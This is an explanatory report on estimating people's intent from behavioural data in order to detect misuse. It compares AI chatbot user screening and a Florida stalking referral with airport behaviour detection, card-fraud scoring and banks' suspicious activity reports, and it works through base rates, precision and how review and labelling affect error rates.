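# Inferring Intent from Behavioural Data to Detect Misuse of AI Systems

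## What inferring intent means, and how error rates behave when offenders are rare

Intent inference means estimating what a person means to do from what they have done, typed or bought. Banks do a version of it when they screen card payments for fraud. Their software compares each payment with past patterns and gives it a risk score, which ranks it by the estimated chance of fraud. Companies that run AI chatbots now screen their users in a broadly similar way, looking for people who may mean harm. Both use behavioural data, meaning records of people's actions, such as payments, logins, timing, device details and, for chatbots, the text of requests. How well the bank's method suits the AI company's problem depends a good deal on what the software is looking for and how rare that is.

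A Florida case shows what a chatbot flag can look like. In May 2026 OpenAI alerted the FBI to a 25-year-old ChatGPT user in Palm Beach County. Over roughly two months, according to *Man Flagged by ChatGPT Pleads Guilty in Stalking Case* (Colton, 2026), he had described an escalating plan to kill his ex-girlfriend and himself, with weapons he claimed to have bought and details of her schedule and whereabouts. The FBI notified the county sheriff's office. A deputy read the user's messages without ChatGPT's replies and found a pattern of "rehearsal and planning", in the words of a *Palm Beach Post* report quoted in *ChatGPT Reports Man To FBI After Disturbing Threats* (Berrien). Detectives then compared the chats with anonymous harassing messages that the woman had received and kept, and said the messages matched details unique to him.

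He pleaded guilty in August to written threats to kill, aggravated stalking and unlawful use of a communication device. The judge withheld adjudication, which spared him a felony record, and gave him eight years of probation. His lawyer said he had never had the guns, according to Asia Business Daily's *US Man Who Told ChatGPT "I'll Kill My Ex-Girlfriend" Arrested*.

### Acts, attempts and purposes

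A system of this kind may be designed to detect a completed act, an attempt under way, or a purpose that the person has not yet acted on. The Florida account contained evidence of all three. The threatening texts were completed acts. Tracking the woman's movements looks like part of an attempt, and buying guns would have been another part if he had bought any. The planned killing was a purpose he had announced. All three charges concern things he had already done, so the court never had to decide whether he would have carried out the killing, and his arrest in May means this cannot be known.

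That last point makes it hard to measure how well detection works. Measurement needs ground truth, meaning later evidence that shows whether a flag was right. Completed acts tend to produce it, as when a card customer disputes a payment or a stalking victim has kept the messages. An attempt leaves traces, but somebody has to look for them. A bare purpose may leave no evidence beyond the text that was flagged, and a successful intervention prevents the act that would have shown it was needed. Yet detection is most valuable at these earlier stages, because preventing a killing means catching the purpose or the attempt.

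Inferring purpose from behaviour requires an assumption about who else behaves that way. In *Monitoring AI Services for Misuse*, Javadi, Norval and colleagues propose "misuse indicators", patterns in the use of an AI service that warrant a closer look. Their example is a customer who runs many different faces through a face-detection service over time, which could mean that the customer is conducting surveillance. A photo-album app would also send in many different faces, so the indicator's usefulness depends on how many such apps there are for each customer conducting covert surveillance, which can't be determined from the usage pattern.

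Text has the same difficulty. Many questions about violence are dual-use, meaning that a legitimate user and a wrongdoer could ask them in the same words. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) acknowledges that people talk about violence in ways that are fictional, historical, political or personal, and that a message harmless on its own can look worse as part of a pattern across conversations. A first-person plan with a date in it is much stronger evidence than a question about rifles, because far fewer innocent people write one, though some do in fiction or in a rage that passes. The strength of the Florida flag, before any detective had compared it with anything, depends on how many people type such things and never act, and the man's chats don't contain that information.

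### Precision when offenders are rare

Four numbers describe the problem. The base rate is the share of the population that is truly of the kind sought. Recall is the share of guilty cases that the detector flags. The false positive rate is the share of innocent cases that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are truly guilty, and it is the one that anybody holding a flag and wondering what to do about it needs to know. It follows from the other three:

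precision = (recall × base rate) / (recall × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate))

The top of the fraction is the guilty people flagged, and the bottom is everybody flagged.

Suppose a service has 100 million accounts, of which 1,000 belong to people planning serious harm, a base rate of 1 in 100,000. A detector with 90% recall and a 0.1% false positive rate flags 900 of the 1,000 planners. It also flags 0.1% of the other 99,999,000 accounts, which is 99,999 people. Its precision is therefore 900 / 100,899, or about 0.9%, with about 111 false flags for each correct one.

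This detector is 900 times as likely to flag a guilty account as an innocent one (90% against 0.1%), but its precision is low because innocent accounts outnumber guilty ones by 99,999 to 1. Better recall would help little, since a detector that caught all 1,000 planners with the same false positive rate would have a precision of only 1.0%. Precision would rise to about 8% if the false positive rate were cut tenfold, to 0.01%, or if planners were ten times as common. On a test sample that is half guilty and half innocent, a detector with the same error rates would have a precision of 99.9%, so a precision figure means little unless the reader knows the mix of cases behind it.

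The precision a detector needs depends on what happens to the people it flags. At 0.9% precision, a company might reasonably have the chatbot answer more cautiously for a while. OpenAI announced a similar measure in October 2026. When recent chats show warning signs of violence, ChatGPT is to be more conservative with information that someone could misuse, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). Sending police to 100,899 homes to find 900 planners would be much harder to justify.

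### What a second look adds

The usual remedy is to have people review what the software flags before acting on it. At OpenAI, automated systems flag an account or conversation, and trained staff then read it in context. OpenAI concedes that the software may pick up signals "without fully capturing intent or nuance". Staff investigate the more serious cases further, and the company notifies the police when it sees an imminent and credible risk to others. Such a report, made on the company's own initiative, is called a referral.

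In the invented example, suppose reviewers keep 90% of the correct flags and only 1% of the false ones. That leaves 810 planners and about 1,000 innocent people, so precision rises from 0.9% to about 45%. Recall falls further, since the two stages together miss 190 of the 1,000 planners. At ten minutes per account, the review would also take about 16,800 hours.

The jump comes entirely from the 1%, and that is the number to be suspicious of. It treats the reviewer as a fresh test, one whose mistakes have nothing to do with the software's. But the innocent accounts that reach the reviewer are no random sample of innocent accounts. They are the ones whose text most resembles planning, which is how they came to be there. A reviewer with more skill or more context than the software will still clear many of them, having noticed that the "victim" is a character in a novel or that the user was quoting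 a news story. Where the text is truly ambiguous the reviewer has the same words to go on as the software had, and will tend to make the same mistake. The gain shrinks quickly as that happens:

| Share of false flags that reviewers keep | Innocent people still flagged | Planners still flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 1,000 | 810 | 45% |
| 5% | about 5,000 | 810 | 14% |
| 20% | about 20,000 | 810 | 4% |
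| 50% | about 50,000 | 810 | 1.6% |

New evidence breaks the dependence. In Florida, that evidence was the messages the woman had kept on her phone, which came from outside the chats and could have failed to match them. The deputy who read the logs was only reviewing the same text again, without the replies.

Reviewers also miss real threats. Months before the 2026 shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, OpenAI's staff reviewed an account belonging to the perpetrator and banned it, but did not tell the police. O’Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, told the Canadian government that they had found no "credible and imminent planning". Under a looser standard, the company would report more such accounts to the police, but also more innocent ones.

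Few flags lead to a police referral. OpenAI's post of 30 October reported over 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026 but, as Bot Mutiny notes, gave no breakdown. That is a tiny number compared with the hundreds of millions of users that O'Leary mentions. It suggests a strict filter, but the count doesn't measure its precision. Measuring that would require knowing what the police found in each case, and in cases that were pure talk, there may have been nothing to find either way.

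### Reading purpose at the airport

The United States has already tried to infer intent from behaviour on a large scale, with hardly any ground truth. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens air passengers, began testing its Screening of Passengers by Observation Techniques (SPOT) programme in 2003 and deployed it widely from 2007. By 2012, the programme had about 3,000 behaviour detection officers at 176 airports and had cost about $900 million. These figures come from *Aviation Security* (2013), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress.

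The stated aim was to find passengers with "mal-intent". Officers learned 94 signs of stress, fear and deception, along with related indicators, and a points system for adding them up. They watched the queue and chatted with passengers, spending less than 30 seconds on each on average. Anyone whose points passed a threshold went to a second stage, about 13 minutes of casual questions and a search of their person and bags, while officers kept looking for signs. Officers called in the police if the points passed a second, higher threshold or if they discovered something such as a forged document. Automated flagging followed by review has the same basic design.

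GAO found little evidence that the signs worked. Reviews covering more than 400 studies found that people could spot deception from behaviour with 54% accuracy, compared with about 50% for guessing. One of the reviews found that training in fields such as law enforcement made no difference. Fidgeting and lack of eye contact were only weakly linked to lying, and in some experiments people moved their hands and feet less when they lied, not more. Deception is also only a proxy for intent to attack, on which there was little research. JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, had pointed out in 2008 that even if abnormal behaviour and guilt were correlated, this would not show that the guilt had caused the behaviour.

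Officers didn't apply the signs consistently, either. The auditors interviewed 25 officers, and 21 said that colleagues could interpret certain behaviours differently. Referral rates ranged from 0 to 26 per 160 hours of work, and an officer's airport explained more of the variation than anything else the auditors tested. TSA replied that passengers differ between airports, which is plausible, but it could not supply the data to check this.

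At 49 airports over two years, officers sent about 61,000 passengers to the second stage. They called the police about roughly 8,700 of them, and the police arrested 365, or 0.6% of the 61,000. The arrests were for things like outstanding warrants, suspected drugs, forged papers and undeclared currency, which are completed offences that came to light once an officer looked closely at somebody. They don't show whether anyone meant to attack an aircraft, so the 0.6% can't be read as the programme's precision. Air marshals forwarded 50 to 60 cases to other agencies to check for links to terrorism, but TSA rarely if ever heard what came of them.

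The Department of Homeland Security, TSA's parent, reported a more favourable result. Its 2011 validation study found SPOT between 4 and 52 times as likely as random selection to pick out a "high-risk" passenger, depending on the outcome counted. GAO found faults in the comparison, one of which applies directly to two-stage review. Passengers whom officers chose for their behaviour entered the second stage with the points they had already collected, while randomly chosen passengers entered with few or none. Both groups had the same threshold for referral to the police, so the first group was closer to it before anybody had asked a question, and only passengers referred to the police could be counted among the arrests. The second stage therefore counted the first stage's suspicion again as if it were new evidence. The officers also knew which passengers had been chosen at random.

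Even if the figure of 52 were right and applied to attackers, SPOT would stop about 190,000 people for each attacker it picked out, assuming one passenger in ten million was an attacker. The real base rate was unknown even for the study's much broader "high-risk" group.

The department rejected the audit's recommendation to limit funding and disputed its reading of both the study and the research. The auditors had not shown that the signs were useless, and said the study's data could not settle the question either way. The lack of proof that SPOT worked applies only partly to chatbots, because a chat log is far better evidence than a fidget, since some users state their purpose outright. The lack of feedback applies to both. One of the audit's few hopeful findings was that interviewers detected deception better when they asked questions the person had not anticipated. That may also hold for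 chatbots, where such questions would be a second stage that gathers new evidence.

TSA cut the programme's funding and shortened its list to 36 indicators, including the way a person swallows and how wide their eyes are open. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2017), published that July, found that 175 of the 178 sources TSA had cited in support of the indicators offered no valid evidence for them. Most were news articles, opinion pieces, presentations and screenshots of medical websites. Twenty-eight of the 36 indicators had no valid evidence at all. About 2,660 officers were still at work by then, according to The Fiscal Times' *TSA Agents Ferreting Out Terrorists May Be Flying Blind*, and TSA began training its screeners on the new list in August, according to HSToday.

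## Fraud scoring of card payments

TSA officers seldom learned whether a passenger they had picked out was dangerous. Banks get more feedback, because a cardholder who finds an unfamiliar payment on a statement will usually complain. If scoring people's behaviour works anywhere, it should therefore work for card fraud.

Banks also have an easier question to answer, because they usually need to know only whether the buyer is the cardholder, not what the buyer intends. In around 97% of fraudulent card payments, the fraudster placed the order directly, often with stolen card details, according to official European figures in the European Banking Authority and European Central Bank's *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* (2025). The cardholder's past behaviour is good evidence of whether the cardholder is the one placing an order.

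### From checkout to verdict

An online shop's payment software may start collecting data when a buyer arrives, well before they enter a card number. Stripe's *Advanced fraud detection*, a guide for businesses that use this payment processor, lists the amount, date and shipping address, traits of the browser, screen and device, mouse activity, and the time spent on each page. Bots move through a checkout much faster than people. Fraudsters often paste the card number instead of typing it, and Adyen, another processor, records pasting too. The buyer's IP address gives a rough location. Bursts of activity are also evidence of fraud. Stripe's *Identity risk scoring* gives the example of 50 sign-ups from one small part of a network within an hour, and a thief testing a list of stolen card numbers produces a similar burst.

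Typing rhythm and mouse movements, known as behavioural biometrics, can help to tell a person from a bot or, with much more difficulty, one person from another. Stripe does not link its activity data across shopping sessions or sites, so it cannot use the data to learn how a particular cardholder types. *A Review of Several Keystroke Dynamics Methods* (2025) tested one method of recognising people by their typing on four datasets. Its plots show equal error rates of 10% to 21%, though its text gives a figure of around 35%. The equal error rate is the error rate when a system is set to reject genuine users as often as it accepts impostors, so even at 10%, a bank that relied on typing alone would turn away one genuine customer in ten.

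Device and activity data are valuable as one input among many. Stripe's *Risk factors recommendations* puts the improvement to its fraud model from these data at 36%, compared with 12% from the IP address, 11% from the customer's email, 3% from the name and 1% from the billing address. This order makes sense because a thief with stolen card details may also have the cardholder's name and address, but is unlikely to have their laptop.

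The next step is to compare the payment with the cardholder's history. European rules normally require strong customer authentication for online payments, which means customers must prove who they are in two independent ways, such as with a password and a code on their phone. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) lets payment companies skip this authentication for low-risk payments. The company must combine the customer's spending patterns, payment history and location, along with any departure from the usual pattern, into a risk score for the payment. The amount must be below a cap, and the company's own fraud rate for that type of payment must be at or below a reference rate. This last condition depends on someone being able to count the fraud, and a company whose scores miss too much of it can no longer use them to skip authentication.

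An unusual payment may still be genuine. Visa's *A tale of two transactions* (2024) describes a fictional customer who earns a big bonus and tries to buy an electric car, but her bank declines the payment because it doesn't fit her habits. A better system would weigh the unusual amount against all the other data it has, such as whether she is using a phone and location she has used before.

A statistical model does this weighing, after learning from past payments that the bank has labelled as fraudulent or genuine. Many of the studies below use LightGBM, which builds a long series of small decision trees. Each tree sorts payments by simple tests, such as whether the amount is far above the cardholder's average, and each new tree corrects errors left by the earlier ones. The model outputs a score that can serve as an estimated chance of fraud. The system uses the score to approve the payment,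 decline it, or ask the buyer to prove that they are the cardholder. Stripe's model uses over 1,000 signals and takes less than 100 milliseconds, according to ByteByteGo's *How Stripe Detects Fraudulent Transactions Within 100 ms*.

### Where to draw the line

Let p be the chance that the headphones payment is fraudulent, L the loss if the bank approves a fraud, and C the cost of refusing a good customer. Approving costs p × L on average, and declining costs (1 − p) × C. Declining is therefore cheaper when

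p × L > (1 − p) × C

Multiplying out the right-hand side and collecting the terms in p gives p × (C + L) > C, so the threshold is

p* = C / (C + L)

With L = $100 and C = $5, p* is 5/105, or about 4.8%. At a score of 2%, approving costs $2.00 on average and declining costs $4.90, so the bank should approve. At 10%, approving costs $10.00 and declining costs $4.50, so it should decline.

This threshold is so low that a bank following the rule will refuse a buyer who is 95% likely to be honest. Among payments right at the threshold, it turns away 20 honest customers for each fraudster, which is the ratio of L to C. The bank doesn't have to believe that a customer is guilty to refuse the payment, and the rule is tolerable because a refusal costs so little.

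The threshold also depends on the payment amount. With the same C, it falls to 0.5% for a $1,000 laptop and rises to 20% for a $20 book. C is harder to estimate than L because it includes lost future business. Visa reports that customers are 2.5 times less likely to use a card again after more than three declines, though they may also abandon such cards for other reasons.

Challenging the buyer changes the sums a great deal. Suppose that texting a code to the cardholder's phone costs an honest buyer 50 cents' worth of bother and still lets 10% of frauds through. A challenge then costs (1 − p) × $0.50 + p × $10 on average. Comparing this with the other two costs gives two thresholds:

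- approve below about 0.55%
- challenge between 0.55% and 31%
- decline above 31%

The bank now refuses a payment outright only when the chance of fraud exceeds 31%, instead of 4.8%. These numbers are invented, but any check that is cheap and hard for a thief to pass will also raise the threshold for refusal.

European figures suggest that challenges reduce fraud. In 2024, card payments within the European Economic Area (EEA) made without strong authentication had twice the fraud rate of those made with it, although companies don't choose at random which payments to check. The evidence for the scores alone is weaker. Online card payments that companies exempted as low-risk had a fraud rate of about 0.08% to 0.09% by value, barely below the 0.091% for all online card payments. Perhaps the scores did identify safer payments, but skipping the second check cancelled the benefit. The EBA and ECB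 also suggest that fraudsters aim for payments likely to qualify for an exemption.

The formula assumes that scores are accurate as probabilities, so that about 5% of payments scored at 5% are fraudulent. It also assumes that whoever sets the threshold bears both costs, which is often untrue. Customers bore 38% of card fraud losses in the EEA in 2024, and merchants paid for 49.9% of US debit card fraud in 2023, according to Mass Market Retailers' *Fed report*. A bank that bears only half of a $100 loss would set its threshold at 9.1%. The bank also counts the harm to a customer stranded at a ticket machine only to the extent that it loses money as a result.

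### How banks find out whether they were right

If the bank approves the payment for the headphones and the cardholder later disputes it, the bank uses the dispute as its ground truth for whether the payment was fraudulent. Disputes are usually handled through a chargeback, in which the bank reverses the payment and the shop can contest the reversal.

Chargebacks are imperfect labels for fraud. Hayashi, Markiewicz and Sullivan (2016), in *Chargebacks*, found that fraud was the stated reason for only about half of them. Merchants were liable in 70% to 80% of cases, but liability doesn't prove that a thief made the payment. Some customers dispute payments they did make, and others never notice a small fraud. Even so, cardholders usually know whether they made a payment, and have a reason to dispute it if they didn't.

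The labels also arrive late. *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022) found that in a working system, only 1% of compromised cards were blocked within an hour of the first fraud and 30% within a day, but a large majority were blocked within a week to ten days. Disputes can take much longer to settle. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) reports that payment companies commonly use observation windows of 120 days or more when they evaluate a model. Until the window closes, some payments that look genuine are frauds that nobody has reported yet.

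Banks can partly overcome the delay in labels by having investigators check alerts. *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018) describes a system that takes a weighted average of the scores from two models, one trained on older payments whose labels have had time to arrive and the other on recent alerts that investigators have checked. This lets the system react to a new type of fraud before most of the disputes come in.

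A declined payment is a harder problem because it never gets a true label. If the bank refuses the payment for the headphones, there is no purchase to dispute, so the bank can't observe what would have happened. *Turning the Tables* (Jesus, Pombal and colleagues, 2022) calls this selective labelling. Complaints don't supply the missing labels. Riskified's *How Consumers Respond To False Declines* notes that few refused customers contact the shop, and that fraudsters also complain about being "wrongly" declined.

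Missing labels do more damage than late ones. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) explains that performance figures are merely out of date when the delay is unrelated to the model and the true label. But the figures become biased if the model's own decisions determine which labels arrive. If a model wrongly refuses every customer from one town, for example, there will be no good payments from that town to reveal the mistake.

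One remedy is to approve a random sample of the payments that the model would have declined. Suppose a bank approves 200 such payments of $100 each and a tenth of them turn out to be fraudulent. The bank loses about $2,000 and learns that roughly 90% of those refusals would have blocked honest customers. Payment companies can afford experiments like this because the worst outcome is a modest loss of money.

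### How accurate the scores are

The best-known public test set holds 284,807 payments that European cardholders made in September 2013, of which 492 (0.17%) were fraudulent. A model that approved every payment would be 99.8% accurate and catch no fraud, so accuracy is not a useful measure here. The precision formula from the previous section is more informative. The table applies the same detector as before, with 90% recall and a 0.1% false positive rate, to four populations.

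| Population | Base rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Card payments in the 2013 test set | 0.17% | 61% |
| Online card payments, EEA, 2024 | 0.068% | 38% |
| All card payments, EEA, 2024 | 0.015% | 12% |
| The invented chatbot users planning serious harm | 0.001% | 0.9% |

The 2024 rates come from the EBA and ECB, who counted 17.06 million fraudulent payments among 111.05 billion. They cover only frauds that succeeded despite screening, so the rate of attempts must be higher, and a real system with these error rates would have somewhat higher precision than the table shows. By value, fraud made up 0.033% of card spending, and the average fraudulent payment was about €76. Fraud losses were higher on American debit cards, at $17.63 per $10,000 spent in 2023, more than double the 2011 rate, according to Independent Banker's *Fed report* (2025), which summarises Federal Reserve data on larger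 card issuers.

Figures for commercial systems are scarcer and come mostly from sources with a commercial interest. ByteByteGo reports that Stripe's model correctly classifies 99.9% of legitimate payments, and that about 1 in 1,000 online payments is fraudulent. At those rates, about half of the payments the model flagged would be legitimate, even if it caught every fraud.

The evidence on wrongly declined customers is even worse. In 2014, the research firm Javelin surveyed 3,200 American consumers about card declines in a study commissioned by Riskified, a fraud-prevention company. Digital Transactions' *Lost Sales From Unfounded Rejections Dwarfs Actual Fraud Losses, Report Says* reported that about 15% of cardholders, or 33 million adults, had at least one payment wrongly declined in a year. These declined sales came to $118 billion, against $9 billion of actual card fraud. But cardholders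 may not know why a payment failed, and many would have paid another way, so the $118 billion overstates what shops lost. *Addressing the Threat of False Positive Declines* (Marchini, 2018), also from Javelin, put the share of consumers affected in 2017 at 6.7%. The lower figure may reflect a real improvement or a different way of counting.

Even a very good detector could produce a figure of 15% a year. Someone who makes 300 card payments a year has a 15% chance of at least one wrongful decline if the false positive rate is only 0.054%, assuming that errors fall at random. The more often people use a service, the more likely they are to be wrongly flagged at least once.

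### Who bears the errors

Errors don't fall at random, though, and their pattern is hard to study in card data. The 2013 test set replaces almost all the original details with anonymous numerical combinations, so nobody can use it to check how a model treats different groups. The best public evidence comes from a related problem, fraud in online applications for bank accounts. Fraudsters apply with a stolen or invented identity, then use the account to receive illicit payments or run up debt on its credit line.

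In 2022, Jesus and colleagues, most of whom worked for the fraud-detection company Feedzai, released the Bank Account Fraud datasets, six sets of a million synthetic applications to open bank accounts. To make them, the team added noise to a real bank's records to protect privacy, trained a generative model on the result, and sampled from the model. They then trained 100 LightGBM models on the first six months of data and tested them on the last two, setting each model's threshold to flag 5% of honest applicants. On the main dataset, the best-performing models flagged honest applicants older than 50 at more than three times the rate of younger ones.

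This is much less precise than payment scoring, because an applicant is new to the bank and has no payment history to compare with. On the bank's original records, the team's model caught 75.4% of frauds at the same 5% setting. With a fraud rate of about 1.2%, that gives a precision of roughly 15%, or between five and six honest people flagged for each fraudster.

Part of the age gap follows from arithmetic. In the main dataset, 1.8% of applications from the older group are fraudulent, compared with 0.9% from the younger. The researchers suggest that fraudsters prefer to impersonate older people because banks give them larger credit lines. If so, honest older applicants face more refusals because criminals like to pose as them. Pombal, Cruz and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Unfairness in Fraud Detection through Model and Data Bias Interactions*, use a rearrangement of the precision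 formula that makes the link clear:

false positive rate = base rate / (1 − base rate) × (1 − precision) / precision × recall

If precision and recall are the same for two groups, the group with twice the base rate of fraud will have about twice the false positive rate, whatever algorithm is used. To equalise the false positive rates, a bank must accept unequal precision or unequal recall, and lower recall for older applicants would mean missing more of the thieves who impersonate them. Pombal and colleagues saw this pattern when they added artificial groups to data on over 500,000 real applications to a large European bank. When one group had four times the fraud rate of the other, every type of model they tried produced disproportionately many false positives and fewer missed frauds in the group with more fraud.

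But doubling the base rate explains only a twofold gap, and the measured gap was more than threefold. The rest must come from lower precision or higher recall among older applicants. Jesus and colleagues also built a dataset in which one group had about five times the fraud rate of the other, and were surprised to find the models no less fair on it than on the main dataset. Base rates therefore matter, but they don't fully determine how unfair a given model will be.

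*Evaluating Fairness in Transaction Fraud Models* (Kamalaruban, Drage and colleagues, 2024) compared fraud models' results for men and women on public synthetic data. It found significant gaps in false alarms and in protection against fraud. Removing gender from the models' inputs did not help, probably because other inputs were correlated with it. Some of the gaps were easy to miss because they were small in absolute terms. If a model wrongly flags 0.1% of one group's payments and 0.2% of the other's, the difference is only 0.1 percentage points, but the second group's false alarm rate is twice as high. Banks often can't make this comparison for their own customers because privacy rules and other regulations restrict access to demographic data.

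There is less evidence on income. The Bank Account Fraud datasets record it, but Jesus and colleagues reported results only for age. *Reinforcement-Guided Hyper-Heuristic Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) uses the same datasets but groups people by income and employment as well as age, while *Fair for a few* (2025) still splits them by age, at 50. These studies can test remedies, but they can't show whether banks in general make the same errors, because all the data are derived from one bank's records. The stakes are also higher than for a purchase of headphones, since EU law treats a basic bank account as a right. EU law also limits decisions that rest on a score alone.

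### The conditions that make it work

Although card fraud is a small share of payments, seventeen million successful frauds a year give European banks plenty of examples to learn from, many of them variations on the same few methods. The invented chatbot service had only 1,000 planners, and nobody had labelled them. A detector for them would have to rely on far fewer examples, or on a theory of what planning looks like.

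Feedback also has to arrive before fraudsters change their methods. One of the Bank Account Fraud datasets simulates such a change by including useful clues in the first six months of data and removing them from the last two, and the models did much worse on it. Banks can recover from such a change because new disputes keep supplying labels, and most compromised cards are discovered within days. Without new labels, nobody would notice that a model was still scoring people by outdated clues.

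The losses are bounded as well. A card has a limit, a refund can fully compensate the victim, and a bank that sets its threshold badly can adjust it next month. Without such a bound, the cost formula gives strange results. If L is $10 million and C is still $5, the threshold drops to 0.00005%, and the bank would refuse almost anyone. Raising C to reflect the true cost of a serious accusation raises the threshold again, but it then depends on two numbers that nobody knows well.

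Finally, a text message can correct most of the errors. The cardholder confirms the purchase, and it goes through a minute later. This works because the cardholder knows the answer and has the phone, which the thief usually lacks. It works far less well when the question is about purpose. Unlike in card fraud, the main problem in bank transfer fraud is now criminals who trick the real customer into sending the money. These scams made up 74% of the value of fraudulent transfers in 2024. Customers bore about 85% of the losses from transfer fraud. A tricked customer has the right phone and the usual laptop, and will confirm the payment if asked. Asking chatbot users whether they mean any harm would work even less well, since honest and dishonest users would give the same reply.

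AI companies do have one problem that meets most of these conditions, which is theft of their own service. In 2026 Stripe extended its card-fraud tools to cover customers who cycle through free trials, open multiple accounts or run up computing bills they never intend to pay. This abuse is common, the loss is financial, and an unpaid invoice serves as the label.

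## Suspicious activity reports filed by banks

Banks also look for money laundering, in which criminals pass the proceeds of crime through accounts so that the money looks legitimate. Banks have no unpaid invoices or disputed payments to learn from here. The launderer is often the real account holder, so checking who is making the payment doesn't help. The bank has to judge what the money is for, which is much closer to an AI company's problem than card scoring is. American banks look for laundering under the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 and later additions to it.

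### From alert to report

The process usually starts when a bank's monitoring software raises an alert, perhaps because a transfer doesn't fit the customer's habits. Negative news coverage of a customer can also trigger an alert, according to Baer (2017), who testified to Congress on behalf of the banking industry. An analyst then investigates, and may ask the customer what a payment was for. If the analyst still finds the activity suspicious, the bank files a suspicious activity report with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury's financial crime unit. FinCEN keeps the reports in a database that investigators can search.

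The legal duty, in eCFR's *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions*, covers transactions that involve or add up to at least $5,000. A bank must report them if it "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" any of the following:

- The money comes from crime, or somebody is moving it to hide that it does.
- Somebody designed the transaction to evade the Act's requirements.
- The transaction has no apparent lawful purpose or is out of character for the customer, and the bank knows of no reasonable explanation after looking into it.

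The bank has 30 days to file, or 60 if it can't identify a suspect at first. It must also telephone the authorities if the matter is urgent.

Whether a cash deposit is a crime can depend on its purpose. Banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, even if nothing looks wrong. Splitting up a sum to avoid that report is a crime called structuring. A restaurant that deposits $9,500 every Friday because that is what it took in makes the same deposits as a drug dealer who chooses that amount to stay under the limit. FinCEN (2025) and the bank regulators confirmed in October that a bank doesn't have to file a suspicious activity report just because deposits are near the limit. The requirement applies when the bank has some reason besides the amount to suspect evasion.

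### Why banks report too much

A bank must not tell customers that it has reported them. If a court subpoenas the report, the bank must refuse to produce it and notify FinCEN. FinCEN's *Joint Statement on Suspicious Activity Report Confidentiality Considerations Regarding Communications with Customers* (2026) explains that disclosure could alert suspects, deter banks from reporting and endanger the people who file. These are good reasons for secrecy, since a launderer who learns of a report can move the money. But secrecy also prevents an innocent customer from correcting a mistaken report. The customer can't win damages for it either, because the law shields the bank from liability for filing the report and for not disclosing it.

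Failing to report can be very expensive. According to *Regulating tech companies like banks* (Wheeler, 2026), FinCEN fined TD Bank $1.3 billion in 2024 for an inadequate monitoring programme, and the cryptocurrency exchange Binance paid $3.4 billion after never filing a report. Wheeler stresses that these fines punish a bad programme rather than one missed launderer. Even so, Baer testified that compliance officers have strong incentives to file "defensive" reports, which protect the bank if a customer later turns out to be a criminal. Baer was speaking for an industry that wants lighter duties, but the incentive is easy to see in the rules.

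The cost comparison from card payments shows how strong it could be. Suppose that a report costs the bank $500 in staff time, and that failing to report a real launderer costs it $500,000 on average. If p is the chance that the customer is laundering money, filing is cheaper when

p × $500,000 > $500

which means whenever p is above 0.1%. Among customers right at that threshold, the bank would report 999 innocent people for each launderer. For card payments, the fear of losing good customers kept the threshold higher. Secrecy removes most of that fear here, because customers seldom learn that there is anything to be angry about.

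The paperwork for not filing lowered the threshold for reporting further. FinCEN had encouraged banks to document each decision not to file, and banks complained that examiners expected more and more of this documentation. To use invented amounts, if a memo explaining the decision costs $400 and a report costs $500, filing costs only $100 more than not filing, and the threshold falls to 0.02%. If the memo costs as much as the report, the bank saves money by reporting everyone. In September 2025, John Hurley, a Treasury undersecretary, acknowledged the complaint about "increasingly onerous" documentation, according to Mondaq's *FinCEN and Banking Regulators Issue New FAQs on Suspicious Activity Reports*. The following month, FinCEN and the banking regulators told banks that they had no duty to document these decisions.

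### How many reports, and how many dead ends

Financial firms filed 4.8 million suspicious activity reports in the 2025 fiscal year, or about 13,000 a day, up from 4.3 million in 2022, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). These figures include reports from casinos, brokers and money transfer companies. Forvis Mazars' *Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in 2025* (2026) gives a lower total of 4.1 million for the calendar year, including 2.19 million from banks and credit unions. The lower count leaves out follow-up reports on activity that a firm has already reported, which probably explains the gap. Follow-up reports make up roughly 15% of all filings, according to Thomson Reuters' *AI-driven SARs*.

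Official totals count only filed reports, so they don't show how many alerts analysts dismissed. The best-known figures are an industry estimate from the Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large American banks. Its study *Getting to Effectiveness* (2018) found that 19 banks had reviewed about 16 million alerts in a year and filed about 640,000 reports, or one report for every 25 alerts. If each report came from a single alert, 96% of alerts would have led to no report. The true share is somewhat lower because several alerts can feed into one report. This share isn't an error rate, because dismissing an alert doesn't prove that the customer was innocent, and the bank will rarely find out.

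### What investigators do with them

Auditors have tried for years to find out how often investigators use the reports. In 2022, GAO found that law enforcement agencies gave FinCEN only limited data on this, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Government watchdog* (2022). GAO's *Anti-Money Laundering* (2024) found that FinCEN's user surveys had response rates of 2% to 10%, and that nobody had complete government-wide data on the outcomes of money laundering investigations. The Justice Department began building a database of these outcomes on the systems of a drug and organised crime task force, then shut the task force down in 2025.

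The closest figure to a usage rate is for the routine reports on large cash transactions. Law enforcement agencies accessed about 5.4% of these through FinCEN's portal from 2014 to 2023, according to the summary of another GAO audit in RegReport's *Report recommends raising threshold for filing cash transaction reports* (2024). Suspicious activity reports may be accessed more often, since somebody at a bank has found a reason to write each one.

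Defenders of the system can point to real cases. Of the investigations that the criminal branch of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) opened in the 2025 fiscal year, 11.7% originated from a filing under the Act. Nearly nine in ten of those, or about 10% of all its new investigations, started with a suspicious activity report. Guy Ficco, who heads the branch, called the data "often the first signal that something isn't right" in Accounting Today's *IRS-CI uses bank filings in nearly all investigations*. The FBI arrested 5,957 people that year in cases tied to suspicious activity or cash reports, and courts convicted 2,795. The airport programme that looked for signs of "mal-intent" had no comparable results.

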